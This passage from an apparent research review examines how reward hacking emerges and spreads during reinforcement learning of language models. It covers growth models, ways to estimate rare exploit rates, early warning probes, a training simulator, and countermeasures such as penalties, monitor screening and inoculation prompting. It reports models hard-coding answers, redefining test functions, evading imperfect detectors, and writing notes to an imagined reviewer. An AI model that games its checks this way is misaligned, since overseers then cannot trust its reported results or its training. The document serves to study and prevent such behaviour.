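where p₀ is the starting rate of reward-seeking. Suppose reward-seeking rollouts earn 0.8 on average and ordinary ones start at 0.2 and improve with practice. With a learning rate of 1, G is about 3.9. Reward-seeking then needs about 260 environments if it starts in 1 of 1,000 rollouts, and about 2,600 if it starts in 1 of 10,000.

The result is the same if developers divide a fixed number of rollouts among the environments. Reward-seeking then grows no faster than in a single environment, but each ordinary skill gets less practice and takes longer to catch up.

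Meinke finds the same kind of relationship, an approximately straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. The relationship also held in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that varied in difficulty and in similarity to one another. A very low starting rate gives less protection than the single-task formulas suggest, because a more varied set of training tasks can compensate for the low rate.

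The result holds only if reward-seeking brings an advantage on average and carries over between environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. Nobody has measured either condition in a large training run. General skills such as arithmetic and careful debugging also carry over, and the more they do, the sooner the gap closes in every environment. Thinking about the grader also uses tokens, which is a disadvantage if developers penalize long responses.

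Meinke lists further simplifying assumptions: every rollout either is or is not reward-seeking, the effects of different environments simply add up, and better ordinary skills do not help a reward-seeking attempt. Dropping the last assumption would make it easier for reward-seeking to win. He warns against taking the details too seriously and proposes tests on small language models in which researchers can measure, or even set, the advantage and the transfer. Apollo Research has seen reward-seeking reasoning emerge in a real model, but that does not show that varied tasks caused it.

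#### Measuring why a trait spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published on December 3, 2026, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring how strongly different training pressures make a trait more or less common. Meinke wrote the paper with colleagues at Apollo Research and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They tested the framework on several models and reinforcement learning methods.

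Developers cannot tell why a trait is becoming more common from its rate alone. If a model cheats more often on a programming task, the cheating may have earned rewards on that task, or the model may have learned the habit elsewhere. Fixing the task's tests would remove the cause in the first case, but in the second the tests might already be sound, and developers would have to find the environment where the model learned to cheat.

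## Predicting the onset before it happens

Before a run begins, developers can look for an exploit by sampling rollouts from the starting model and checking each one. If the exploit never turns up, its rate is probably low, but how low depends on the number of samples. The probability of missing an exploit with a rate of p in all n samples, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5 percent when p is about

3/n

so after n clean samples, developers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/n.

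If 10,000 samples contain no exploits, the exploit rate could still be as high as 0.03 percent. At that rate, a run of a million rollouts would contain about 300 exploits, even if training did nothing to make them more common. To lower this upper limit to one exploit, developers would need three million samples with no exploits, three times the number of rollouts in the run. Measuring a low rate also takes many samples. A standard error of 10 percent of the rate requires about 100 sightings of the exploit, which takes a million samples if the rate is 1 in 10,000.

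The bound applies only to the tasks, prompts and sampling settings in the test, and only to exploits that the detector recognizes. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that no trial participant had. The framework in *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* includes the question of how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects.

### Estimating rates too low to count

Importance sampling is a way to study behavior that is too rare to count. It draws samples from a source where the behavior is more common and then corrects for the difference. EleutherAI applied it to coding exploits, hoping to detect a growing tendency to cheat before any cheating became visible. The method uses a donor, a copy of the model under study that has learned to cheat. EleutherAI takes the opening words of the donor's reasoning, places them at the start of the other model's reasoning, and lets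 that model continue. The estimated exploit rate is

(1/m) Σ_i E_i · p(y_i)/q(y_i)

where m is the number of attempts, y_i is the opening in attempt i, and E_i is 1 if the attempt ends in an exploit and 0 otherwise. The model under study would write this opening by itself with probability p(y_i), and the donor writes it with probability q(y_i).

Suppose the donor begins 1 in 10 attempts with a certain opening, the model under study does so in 1 of 100,000, and half of the attempts that begin this way end in an exploit. Among 1,000 attempts with the donor's openings, about 100 will begin this way, and about 50 of those will end in an exploit. Each counts as 1/10,000 of an exploit, because the model under study writes the opening 10,000 times less often than the donor. The weighted total is 0.005 exploits in 1,000 attempts, so the estimated rate is 1 in 200,000. Plain sampling would take 200,000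 attempts on average to produce one exploit of this kind.

The estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate is usually too low. If the model under study mostly cheats after openings that the donor rarely writes, the samples will miss most of its cheating.

A similar problem occurs in simpler settings. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often random inputs make a small language model choose a particular rare token. Importance sampling worked better than plain sampling or extrapolating from the model's internal scores. But Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that, for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often finds no input that produces them and returns zero. They also show that the best method depends on which errors matter more. A method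 that tends to overestimate can be the better choice if underestimates are much worse, as they would be for a developer deciding whether a training run is safe.

EleutherAI tested its estimates on GPT-OSS-20B as the model gradually learned to cheat through supervised fine-tuning. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), it also measured the exploit rate by plain sampling:

| Checkpoint | Estimated rate | Measured rate | Estimate too low by a factor of |
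| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 330 million | 1 in 3,400 | 100,000 |
| 6 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 330 | 60 |
| 15 | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 220 | 90,000 |
| 25 | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 91 | 35 |
| 44 | 1 in 83 | 1 in 15 | 6 |

EleutherAI describes the early estimates as two to five orders of magnitude too low, an error that would be dangerous in practice. At checkpoint 1, the estimate implies that a run of a million rollouts would almost certainly contain no exploits, while the measured rate implies about 290. The measured rate is imprecise because it comes from only two exploits, but it isn't off by a factor of 100,000. The estimates were also erratic, falling a thousandfold between checkpoints 6 and 15 while the measured rate rose by half. From checkpoint 76 on, they exceeded 100 percent, which is possible because each estimate is a weighted average of a few samples and isn't constrained to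 be a valid probability.

The early estimates may have been too low because the donor's openings missed the usual route to an exploit. The donor often began to reason about the exploit within its first four words, but most early exploits in the model under study looked accidental and came with no such reasoning. Even at checkpoint 44, when cheating was common and mostly looked deliberate, the first word such as "cheat" or "bypass" typically appeared 41 percent of the way through the reasoning. The hints disguised as specifications may have made accidental exploits unusually common, because a model could trigger one without noticing just by following a hint.

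#### Predicting which exploits emerge

Although the estimates were poor, their trend helped predict which types of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10 percent. EleutherAI scored each type by how steeply its estimate rose over the first two or three checkpoints. It measured success by the AUC, the probability that a type that passed 10 percent had scored higher than one that did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.90 with two checkpoints and 1.00 with three. With openings written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead of the donor, it was 0.27 with two checkpoints and 0.52 with three.

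This was an easy test, as EleutherAI acknowledges. Of the 16 cases, six emerged, all in the model that was learning to exploit. Eight of the other ten came from training on ordinary or unrelated data. A score that only identified which model was learning to exploit, and ranked the types within it at random, would have an average AUC of 0.90. The perfect result also required ranking the six emerging types above the two that stayed rare in the same model, which has a 1 in 28 chance of happening at random.

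Fine-tuning also made the prediction easier than it would be in reinforcement learning. The model received examples of exploits at every step, so the rates rose predictably, whereas in reinforcement learning the rates depend on what the model happens to sample. And EleutherAI had trained the donor on the same types of exploit it was trying to predict, which would be impossible for an exploit nobody has thought of.

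#### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Another approach uses the fact that some prompts are far more likely than others to elicit a behavior. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this probability for each prompt in a small test set and used the ten highest values to predict the highest value in a much larger set. They transformed each probability p into a score

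ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and fitted a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it. Extending the line gives the probability to expect from the riskiest of, say, 90,000 prompts. When they made such predictions from 900 prompts, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

These forecasts concern a finished model receiving more and more queries, but the same method could estimate how likely the starting model is to exploit its most vulnerable training tasks. Measuring the probabilities would be the hard part. Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one fixed text, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical, which takes a single pass through the model, but a model can write an exploit in countless ways and after many kinds of reasoning. When EleutherAI used the probability of example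 exploits placed directly after the prompt, its predictions were no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.50 and 0.45.

### Warning signs during training

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the start of a training run predicts the rest. The study gave forecasting methods and language models the first 20 percent of each of 682 real training runs, along with the run's settings and parts of its code. It scored the forecasts on a scale where 0 is no better than repeating the last observed value and 1 is perfect. The best language model scored 0.66 on the smooth loss curves of pretraining and fine-tuning, but 0.43 on reinforcement learning, where the best of the main curve-fitting methods scored only 0.13. No method reliably identified in advance which runs would fail.

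Those runs were not selected for cheating, but a late takeoff should be especially hard to predict from an early curve. Under the plain policy gradient, an exploit that starts at 0.1 percent has reached only 0.125 percent after a fifth of its waiting period. With 256 rollouts per step, that is a rise from about one exploit every four steps to one every three. Knowing the settings can help more than watching the curve. In another experiment by Zhao and colleagues, runs differed in a code change that took effect only after the observed part. Given a description of the change, the two strongest language models correctly predicted which run would do better in all 36 pairs.

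#### Understanding an exploit before using it

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for an earlier sign than the cheating rate. They tested whether a model learns to understand an exploit before it uses it often, and call this understanding PRIME, after the initials of their title. (It has no connection with Prime Intellect.)

Beigi and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder on competitive programming problems with GRPO. The environment had the same three loopholes as the one in the UK institute's experiment. Each program's reward was the share of tests it passed from an incomplete set. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80 percent of these tests but less than 10 percent of the complete set.

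At each checkpoint, they showed the model a fixed collection of programming tasks with hacked solutions and asked about each one:

- Does the program solve the task?
- Would a limited set of tests accept it?
- Is there a specific way it could pass such tests while failing the task?

Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of hacked solutions for which all three answers received at least a 4.

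The onset in this study is the first checkpoint at which at least 25 percent of rollouts are hacks in two evaluations in a row. It came around step 164. The PRIME score had passed 0.35 about 40 steps earlier, around step 124. Of the three abilities, assessing correctness was the first to pass a threshold of 0.25, at step 27, followed by predicting the test results at step 47 and explaining the exploit at step 103.

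The PRIME score also helped predict later hacking among checkpoints that still had low hacking rates. When fewer than 5 percent of current rollouts were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later averaged 5 percent for checkpoints with a low score and 37 percent for those with a high one. This comparison doesn't account for the step number. Checkpoints with high scores tend to come later in training, so the step number alone might have predicted some of the difference.

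The 40-step lead is measured to the point when cheating becomes frequent, which comes after the first cheat. In one of the paper's examples, the model was already returning an object that counts as equal to anything at step 40, and in its reasoning it treated this as a correct solution. A detector that read every rollout could have caught the exploit long before the PRIME score passed 0.35. Beigi and colleagues call that threshold descriptive. A higher one would shorten the lead, although they report the same order of events for nearby thresholds.

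A high PRIME score shows that a model can recognize and explain an exploit, which reflects knowledge of the exploit more than an inclination to use it. When Beigi and colleagues switched a cheating model to a reward based on the complete tests, its hacking rate fell from 40 to 3 percent, but its PRIME score stayed near 0.73. After they restored the flawed reward, the hacking rate returned to 25 percent within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score therefore could not be used to tell whether the model was currently cheating, but it did reflect how readily the model could start again.

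The probes could also indicate which exploit would spread next. Beigi and colleagues started three new runs from the model at step 180 and closed two of the three loopholes in each. Cheating shifted to the remaining loophole, and the model's ability to explain that exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the exploit did. However, like EleutherAI's donor, the probes require examples of exploits researchers already know.

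### Simulating a training run

Deng and colleagues try to predict the onset, which they define as the point when 50 percent of rollouts contain the exploit, before training starts. Their 325 runs covered 33 training setups and used about 9,000 GPU hours. The starting exploit rate is not enough to predict the onset, since a higher rate does not always mean an earlier onset. The onset also depends on the order of the problems, the number of rollouts and the learning rate, and it varies between repeated runs of the same setup. A useful prediction therefore has to account for the whole setup and give a range of likely onsets.

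Deng and colleagues' simulator, SimHack, tracks the probabilities that a rollout on each problem is correct, a hack or something else. It contains no language model. To set the initial probabilities, they sampled the starting model 1,024 times on each of 992 problems in their main environment. The total, about a million rollouts, is roughly 20 times as many as in an average training run with Qwen3-4B, though sampling alone takes less compute than training.

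The simulator works with log odds, as in the one-parameter equations. For each problem, it adds one offset to the starting log odds of correct solutions and another to those of hacks, both relative to "something else". The offsets start at zero. If the offset for hacks rises to 2, hacks become about 7.4 (e²) times as common relative to other failures.

At each simulated step, the program selects the problems that the real training schedule would use and draws random outcomes for each, such as 16 per problem. It gives each outcome a reward and computes its advantage within its group, as GRPO does. The outcomes then change the offset Δ of every problem and behavior, including problems that were not part of the step:

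g = AΔ + b

M_new = β₁M + (1 − β₁)g

Δ_new = Δ + ρM_new

The term b is a direct push up or down, and A strengthens or weakens the change that has built up so far. Both A and b depend on the outcomes of the current step. M is a running average that smooths the updates, β₁ sets the amount of smoothing, and ρ follows the learning rate. After the update, the program converts the log odds back into probabilities and begins the next step.

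The simulator mainly has to learn how a success on one problem affects behavior on the others. Each problem and behavior has one short list of numbers for how it influences the others and another for how it responds to them. With 992 problems and two behaviors, using a separate number for every combination would require nearly four million numbers for b alone. Deng and colleagues fit the lists to a few real runs, called reference runs, so that the predicted shares of hacks and correct solutions match the observed ones as closely as possible. They can then simulate a new setup 100 times to get the distribution of onsets.

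#### How accurate the predictions are

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B with one random ordering of the problems. They then used it to predict the onset in eight setups with the larger Qwen3-4B, each of which they had run ten times. For comparison, they used five of the ten real runs to predict the other five.

| Measure | Simulator | Five real runs |
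| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across setups | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for predicting the earliest fifth of onsets | 7.9% | 8.3% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions put the eight setups in exactly the right order.

The simulator predicted the onset in real runs better than other real runs did, but the comparison puts the real runs at a disadvantage. The median of five runs is noisy, and when ten runs are split in half, an early median in one half usually means a late one in the other. Someone who knew the typical onset across all ten runs would have an error of roughly half of 23.5 percent, or about 12 percent. The simulator did about as well without seeing any of the ten runs, which is still impressive.

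Both methods have an error of exactly zero on one of the eight setups, which uses a lower learning rate. This is probably because most of its runs never reached 50 percent, in which case the onset counts as the last step. Without this setup, the average errors are 12.9 and 26.9 percent.

The simulator had almost no advantage in predicting the earliest fifth of onsets, which matter most to a developer who wants to stop training before cheating takes over. If the median onset is step 200 but one run in five reaches onset by step 120, training until step 190 is risky.

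Reusing the simulator takes little compute. Its ten reference runs took about 133 GPU hours, less than three runs of Qwen3-4B at 49 hours each. Testing the eight setups with five real runs each would take nearly 2,000 hours. The 133 hours exclude the million starting samples, which setups with the same starting model can share.

#### Choosing the order of the tasks

Deng and colleagues used these predictions to look for problem orderings that would delay cheating. They designed several orderings by hand, chose four that looked promising in the simulator, and tested them in real training. The onset came 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orderings. Before the onset, the models trained with the selected orderings also solved 4.7 percent more problems honestly.

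People had already designed these orderings to delay cheating, so the experiment does not show how much the simulator contributed. Training with some of the handmade orderings that looked unpromising in the simulator would help separate its contribution from the designers'. Across all eight tested orderings, the simulated and real onsets had a rank correlation of 0.79.

Training on easy problems first, a common practice, led to an earlier onset than many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for later, when few honest solutions remain to compete with an exploit the model has already found.

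The fitted simulator can also rank problems by how much rewarding a hack on each one increases hacking on the others. Deng and colleagues report this ranking for the environment where models can pass by satisfying the example tests in the prompt. The top-ranked problem is about coloring a grid, and the program shown for it returns fixed answers for three specific inputs and zero for everything else. The program for the second problem returns its input unchanged unless the input is 1, and the program for the third only reverses and joins some strings. The first program is clearly hard-coded, but the other two could also be poor attempts at a real solution.

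A high rank means that the simulator attributes later cheating on other problems to hacks on that problem, but this attribution could be wrong if several problems often appear in the same steps. A direct test of the ranking would be to retrain without the top-ranked problems and compare that run with one that leaves out an equal number of randomly chosen problems.

### When the starting rate is enough

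In Prime Intellect's experiment with planted words, rarer words generally took longer to spread. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found a similar relationship when they rewarded models for producing an exact movie quote. They trained each model both in its original form and after fine-tuning that made the quote more common:

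| Model | Original: before and after RL | Fine-tuned: before and after RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% → 0.00% | 42.8% → 100% |

In the original Qwen2-7B, the quote's frequency plateaued for about 40 steps before rising sharply. The quote became 20 times as common in Qwen3-1.7B, although Clay and colleagues describe the two smaller original models as failures. Under the plain policy gradient, an increase from 0.48 to 10 percent takes 95 percent of the waiting period, so the run may have ended shortly before the sharp rise. The zeros for Qwen3-8B come from 10,000 samples each, so the true rate could be as high as 0.03 percent.

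These results are compatible with those of Deng and colleagues because the other conditions varied much less. Prime Intellect used one model and one prompt for all its words, and the two columns for each model in the table above differ mainly in the starting rate. In the growth equations, the wait is inversely proportional to the product of the starting rate and the effect of each success. Suppose one model cheats in 2 percent of rollouts and another in 0.5 percent, but each success has ten times as much effect in the second model because it carries over to more problems. Cheating will take off in the second model in 40 percent of the time it takes in the first, despite starting at a quarter of the rate.

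Another experiment by Clay and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single competition mathematics problem, which it solved in 3.9 percent of attempts at the start, close to the starting rate of the quote in Qwen2-7B. Its success rate reached just 10.2 percent when only the right final answer earned a reward, but 92.2 percent when the model also got partial credit for five intermediate steps.

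Deng and colleagues define a hack broadly, which may weaken the relationship further. Their definition includes failed attempts, which earn no reward for passing, so a model that often tries to cheat but seldom succeeds can have a high starting rate and little for training to reinforce. The starting rate might be a better predictor if it counted only hacks that earn the full reward.

### Exploits missing from the reference runs

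SimHack can learn how an exploit spreads only from runs in which the exploit has already appeared and a detector has labeled it. If the small reference models cannot carry out an exploit that the larger model can, the simulator has no data on it. If the detector missed an exploit, it would be counted as a correct solution or another kind of failure, and the predicted onset would be too late. The simulator also learns separate numbers for each problem, so it cannot make predictions for problems absent from the reference runs.

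Deng and colleagues tested changes in model size, problem order, learning rate and number of rollouts, but always fitted the simulator to runs with the same loophole they wanted to predict. A harder test would fit it to runs in which models rewrote the test function, then predict when models start hard-coding the example answers on the same problems.

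## What keeping exploits rare can achieve

Developers can try to make a rare exploit rarer, or give the model fewer chances to try it. Neither removes the reward for cheating, so the exploit can still become common if the model tries it often enough. How much protection these measures give depends on the length of the run.

### Lower rates and longer runs

If an exploit has a constant rate p, a run of N rollouts contains it at least once with a probability of about

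1 − e^(−pN)

This depends only on the product of the rate and the number of rollouts, so a tenfold increase in one cancels a tenfold reduction in the other:

| Run | Exploit rate | Rollouts | Chance that it appears |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 63% |
| Lower rate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| Lower rate, longer run | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 63% |

The exploit also has to spread after it first appears. If the extra rollouts come from ten times as many steps, growth under the 1/p₀ law takes ten times as long, but so does the run, so takeoff comes at the same relative point. If they come from larger batches, the first exploit appears as early as before, but growth still takes ten times as many steps because each update averages over the whole batch. The lower exploit rate therefore keeps some of its benefit, though developers lose part of it if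 they raise the learning rate along with the batch size.

Limiting the number of rollouts works only against very rare exploits. If an exploit appears in each rollout with probability p, a run can have at most about 0.05/p rollouts to keep the chance of it appearing at all below 5 percent. In *Steering RL Training*, the model tried the exploit in 0.09 percent of rollouts before training, so the limit would be 57 rollouts, less than a quarter of one training step. For an exploit that appears once in a million rollouts, the limit would be about 51,000 rollouts, or 200 steps of 256 rollouts each.

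Golechha and colleagues needed larger groups before their document-trained models learned to cheat, which suggests that the limit can matter in practice. The researchers also loosened the upper clipping limit, so the effect of group size alone is unknown. Smaller groups would also have given the models fewer chances to find rare honest solutions.

### Filtering the fine-tuning data

Removing cheats from the fine-tuning data keeps the model from learning them by imitation. In the experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, it also improved honest performance. Qwen2.5-7B almost never cheated after this filtering and ended up solving about 78 percent of the number puzzles, the best result of any countermeasure they tried. They had to check the real answer to every puzzle in the data, but only once, before training.

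The filter left the loophole in place, and cheating would still have earned the full reward. The experiment therefore shows only that the filter delayed the exploit past the end of the run. A longer run might still have led to cheating.

Diluting bad examples with good ones is a weaker measure, and it can seem to work better than it does. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior also behaves badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90 percent of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. But when the prompt asked for the answer in a code-like format, a model trained on only 20 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers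 22 percent of the time.

A fine-tuned model might likewise look honest under general prompts but still cheat often on reinforcement learning tasks that resemble the contaminated examples, though these experiments did not measure cheating for reward.

### Bans and penalties

Khalifa and colleagues also tested measures that act during reinforcement learning, using the version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned from contaminated data:

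| Measure | Cheating | Honest success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Filtered fine-tuning data | Near 0% | About 78% |
| Penalty for detected cheats | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Mild ban in the prompt | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Strict ban in the prompt | Below 20% | Fell to 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |

The mild ban told the model not to modify the test file or the checking function. The strict ban also prohibited any other tricks and warned that they would invalidate the solution. Both reduced cheating faster than the penalties did. But under the strict ban, honest success fell to zero while cheating stayed below 20 percent, so at least four-fifths of the attempts must have failed the test. The low cheating rate therefore partly reflects the model's failure to produce working solutions. Khalifa and colleagues do not explain why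 honest success collapsed.

Bans have given mixed results elsewhere too. In the UK institute's runs, a ban delayed cheating but didn't prevent it. In Prime Intellect's experiment, takeoff came earlier when writing about metals was banned.

A penalty can weaken the reinforcement of an exploit once the model tries it, but it doesn't directly make the exploit rarer at the start. An honest solution earned 1, and a detected cheat earned 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the penalty. Even with the largest penalty, cheating earned more than failing. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, one cheat among seven failures has an advantage of 2.65 whether it earns 1 or 0.25 (ignoring the small reward for formatting). If an honest success replaces one of those failures, the largest penalty lowers the cheat's advantage from 1.73 to 0.28 and raises the honest solution's from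 1.73 to 2.56. A partial penalty therefore works mainly on tasks that the model can sometimes solve.

The penalties also reduced cheating on tasks outside the training environment. Among solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, the share classified as cheating fell from 38 to 15 percent as the penalty increased. On a harder set of programming problems, it fell from 14 to 3 percent.

### Protected and unprotected runs

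*Steering RL Training* tested penalties and screening, which drops flagged rollouts from the update. In the 200-step runs without either, cheating took over after about 80 to 100 steps. The resulting models cheated on 79 percent of the test problems. On another 14 percent, they gave a correct solution but also redefined the test function.

With a perfect detector, a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution kept cheating at about zero. With perfect screening, cheating rose slightly, to 0.9 percent, even though no successful exploit contributed to any update. Rollouts that redefined the test function but also solved the problem still passed the screen and earned the full reward, so training could make the model more likely to redefine the function without ever rewarding a successful exploit.

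Imperfect detectors gave less reliable protection. One of three runs with a 90 percent accurate detector and a penalty still learned to cheat. A few exploits escaped the penalty around step 50, and by about step 100 roughly 20 percent of rollouts were cheating. A penalized exploit earned 0.5 and one that escaped earned 3.5, so the average was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

A wrong but honest program usually earned only 0.5, so cheating was still worthwhile on problems the model couldn't solve. Cheating rose sharply in the protected run at about the same time as in the unprotected ones. Raising the penalty from 3 to 4 would have lowered the average reward for cheating to −0.1, but it would also have punished solutions wrongly flagged as cheating more heavily.

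Screening failed in a different way in another run. The detector came to remove more than half of the rollouts, so the exploits it missed made up a large share of those that remained, and cheating then spread quickly. Removing rollouts can therefore strengthen an exploit that the detector misses.

In the larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, models still learned to cheat in most runs that used a standard detector and a penalty. No method fully prevented cheating without reducing performance somewhat, and the paper warns that monitoring cannot replace careful design of the environment.

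### Asking for the exploit

Inoculation prompting takes the opposite approach to a ban. Developers ask for the unwanted behavior during training and remove the request afterward. The exploit appears more often in training, but the model is supposed to learn to use it only when asked.

Asking for an exploit in the training prompt could limit how much training raises its rate under an ordinary prompt. Suppose a model uses the exploit in 0.1 percent of rollouts under an ordinary prompt and in 50 percent when the prompt asks for it. Training the model to use the exploit in 99 percent of rollouts would raise the log odds by 11.5 under the ordinary prompt, but by only 4.6 with the request. If 60 percent of that smaller increase carries over to the ordinary prompt, the exploit's rate there rises to 1.6 percent, which is far below 99 percent but still 16 times the original rate. A later run without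 the request would therefore find the exploit sooner if the loophole were still open.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method for supervised fine-tuning. When the training data contained programs that cheat on tests, they added an instruction to hard-code the solution. Across four settings, models learned less of the unwanted behavior and kept most of the desired abilities.

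In reinforcement learning, the model must find a behavior itself, so asking for that behavior also changes what the model practices. Khalifa and colleagues described the loophole in the training prompt and removed the description for testing. The model cheated in nearly every training rollout, but the cheating almost disappeared in testing. Honest success dropped early on, which is unsurprising because a model that cheats on nearly every puzzle gets little practice at solving them.

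*Steering RL Training* found weaker protection and large differences between runs. Some models rarely cheated after the researchers removed the request, while others had learned the exploit almost completely. The most protective prompt also reduced programming performance the most.

#### Limiting the wider effects

Another aim of inoculation is to keep a model that cheats from behaving badly in other situations. According to the summary in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), telling the model that cheating was acceptable removed the wider misalignment in Anthropic's original experiment, even though the model still learned to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduces one such prompt, which reads "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", with the explanation that this will help the developers understand their environments.

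The UK institute's attempt to reproduce this result was less encouraging. Golechha and colleagues varied the prompt across six Olmo 7B runs, and runs with inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misalignment on two tests, one about disrupting a monitor and the other about framing a colleague. They describe the results as less clear than Anthropic's. The KL penalty of 0.02 may have reduced the differences between runs, since later runs suggested that misalignment is more common without a penalty. The appendix also sometimes calls all six variants inoculation prompts, which makes it hard to tell which ones did worst.

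Inoculation may also leave misalignment that ordinary tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues found that it prevented misaligned answers to standard questions, but that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could bring those answers back, even prompts with the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller but remained when the model itself had generated the training examples. Training on a model's own outputs is closer to reinforcement learning, but these experiments used supervised fine-tuning.

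*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports at least one reinforcement learning run in which inoculation prompting failed to contain misalignment. Adding a training stage beforehand, on documents meant to have the same effect, worked in every run with one set of documents, but documents on subjects such as baking did not work. *Shallow Beliefs*, however, states in its full title that training on synthetic documents does not inoculate against misalignment from reward hacking.

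Sampling and the update can use different prompts. *Inoculation Adapters* describes a variant of inoculation called recontextualization, in which the model generates rollouts under a prompt that discourages the bad behavior and is then trained on them as if the prompt had encouraged it. This should avoid the many exploits that ordinary inoculation produces, while still teaching the model to associate any that occur with a request for them.

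Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), which cites the company's risk reports. The paper describes inoculation prompting as partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

### Choosing which motives get reinforced

Two rollouts can contain the same exploit but different reasoning. In one, the model might treat the test function as an unfinished part of the task and try to help by completing it. In the other, it might look for a way to fool the checker. Both earn the same reward, but they could lead to different behavior elsewhere.

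The 2026 essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that developers should try to influence this difference. It distinguishes what a model does during training from why the model does it. The essay uses "motivation" for general internal features that help determine the model's behavior across situations. The term does not imply that the model has feelings.

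Many motives can produce the same rewarded action, so the reward provides little information about which one the model should learn. If developers block the action, the model loses reward, and training favors any way around the block. If they change only the motive, the model can still earn the full reward, so the essay argues that there should be less pressure to undo the change. It predicts that companies will work on finding better actions anyway, because that makes models more capable, but that they have less commercial reason to work on motives.

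The paper's proposals include prompts, filtering rollouts by their reasoning, adjusting the model's internal activity and letting the model report faulty tasks, and it counts inoculation prompting among these methods. It acknowledges that filtering may fail, because a model fine-tuned on filtered text can still pick up the properties the filter was meant to remove.

The growth equations give some support to this idea. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that, in a simple model, the more common of two equally rewarded behaviors pulls further ahead. If nine out of ten early exploits came with harmless reasoning, that reasoning could become dominant along with the exploit. Most early exploits in EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment looked accidental. But the two kinds of reasoning may not stay equally rewarded, because a model that deliberately looks for weaknesses in its tests could find exploits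 on many tasks where accidents seldom produce them.

The essay acknowledges several weaknesses in its argument. A model might learn to describe its motives favorably while something else drives its behavior. A model's motives might also affect its later behavior less than its actions do, and no existing experiment cleanly separates the two effects.

One commenter objected that developers should aim for environments without loopholes and for tasks that a helpful, honest assistant would have good reason to do well. In the commenter's view, developers who find cheating should fix the environment and restart training from before the model learned to cheat, because penalizing the model could teach it to hide its reasoning. The commenter accepted methods such as inoculation as a fallback if securing every environment proves too hard.

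Another commenter suggested rewarding reasoning that reflects good values, but asked whether a model could learn to write reasoning that only looks good. The commenter also doubted that the assistant's character would survive very heavy reinforcement learning. This objection is serious because the proposal relies on the model's existing character. If long training replaces that character, influencing the motives behind the first exploits may have little lasting effect.

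A sufficiently capable model might also steer its own training by controlling what it tries.

### Closing loopholes in practice

Closing a loophole removes the reward for an exploit, however often the model tries it. This works only while the loophole stays closed. When Beigi and colleagues restored a flawed reward, cheating returned much faster than it had first appeared. A large developer also has to find the loopholes in a constantly changing collection of environments.

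Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview in February 2026 after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that had never mentioned one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic resumed training from a version saved before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training environments.

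The repairs were essential to this approach because returning to an earlier version of the model only lowers the exploit's rate to what it was then. If the reward stays the same, the exploit will probably spread again. Repairing the environments without going back would have left a model that already used the exploit.

By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. Automated reviews flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each case. The company says reward hacks and configuration errors "started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". In April, it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During that time, it flagged over 10 percent of the environments in use for problems including broken tasks as well as reward hacking, and returned them to use only after repairing them.

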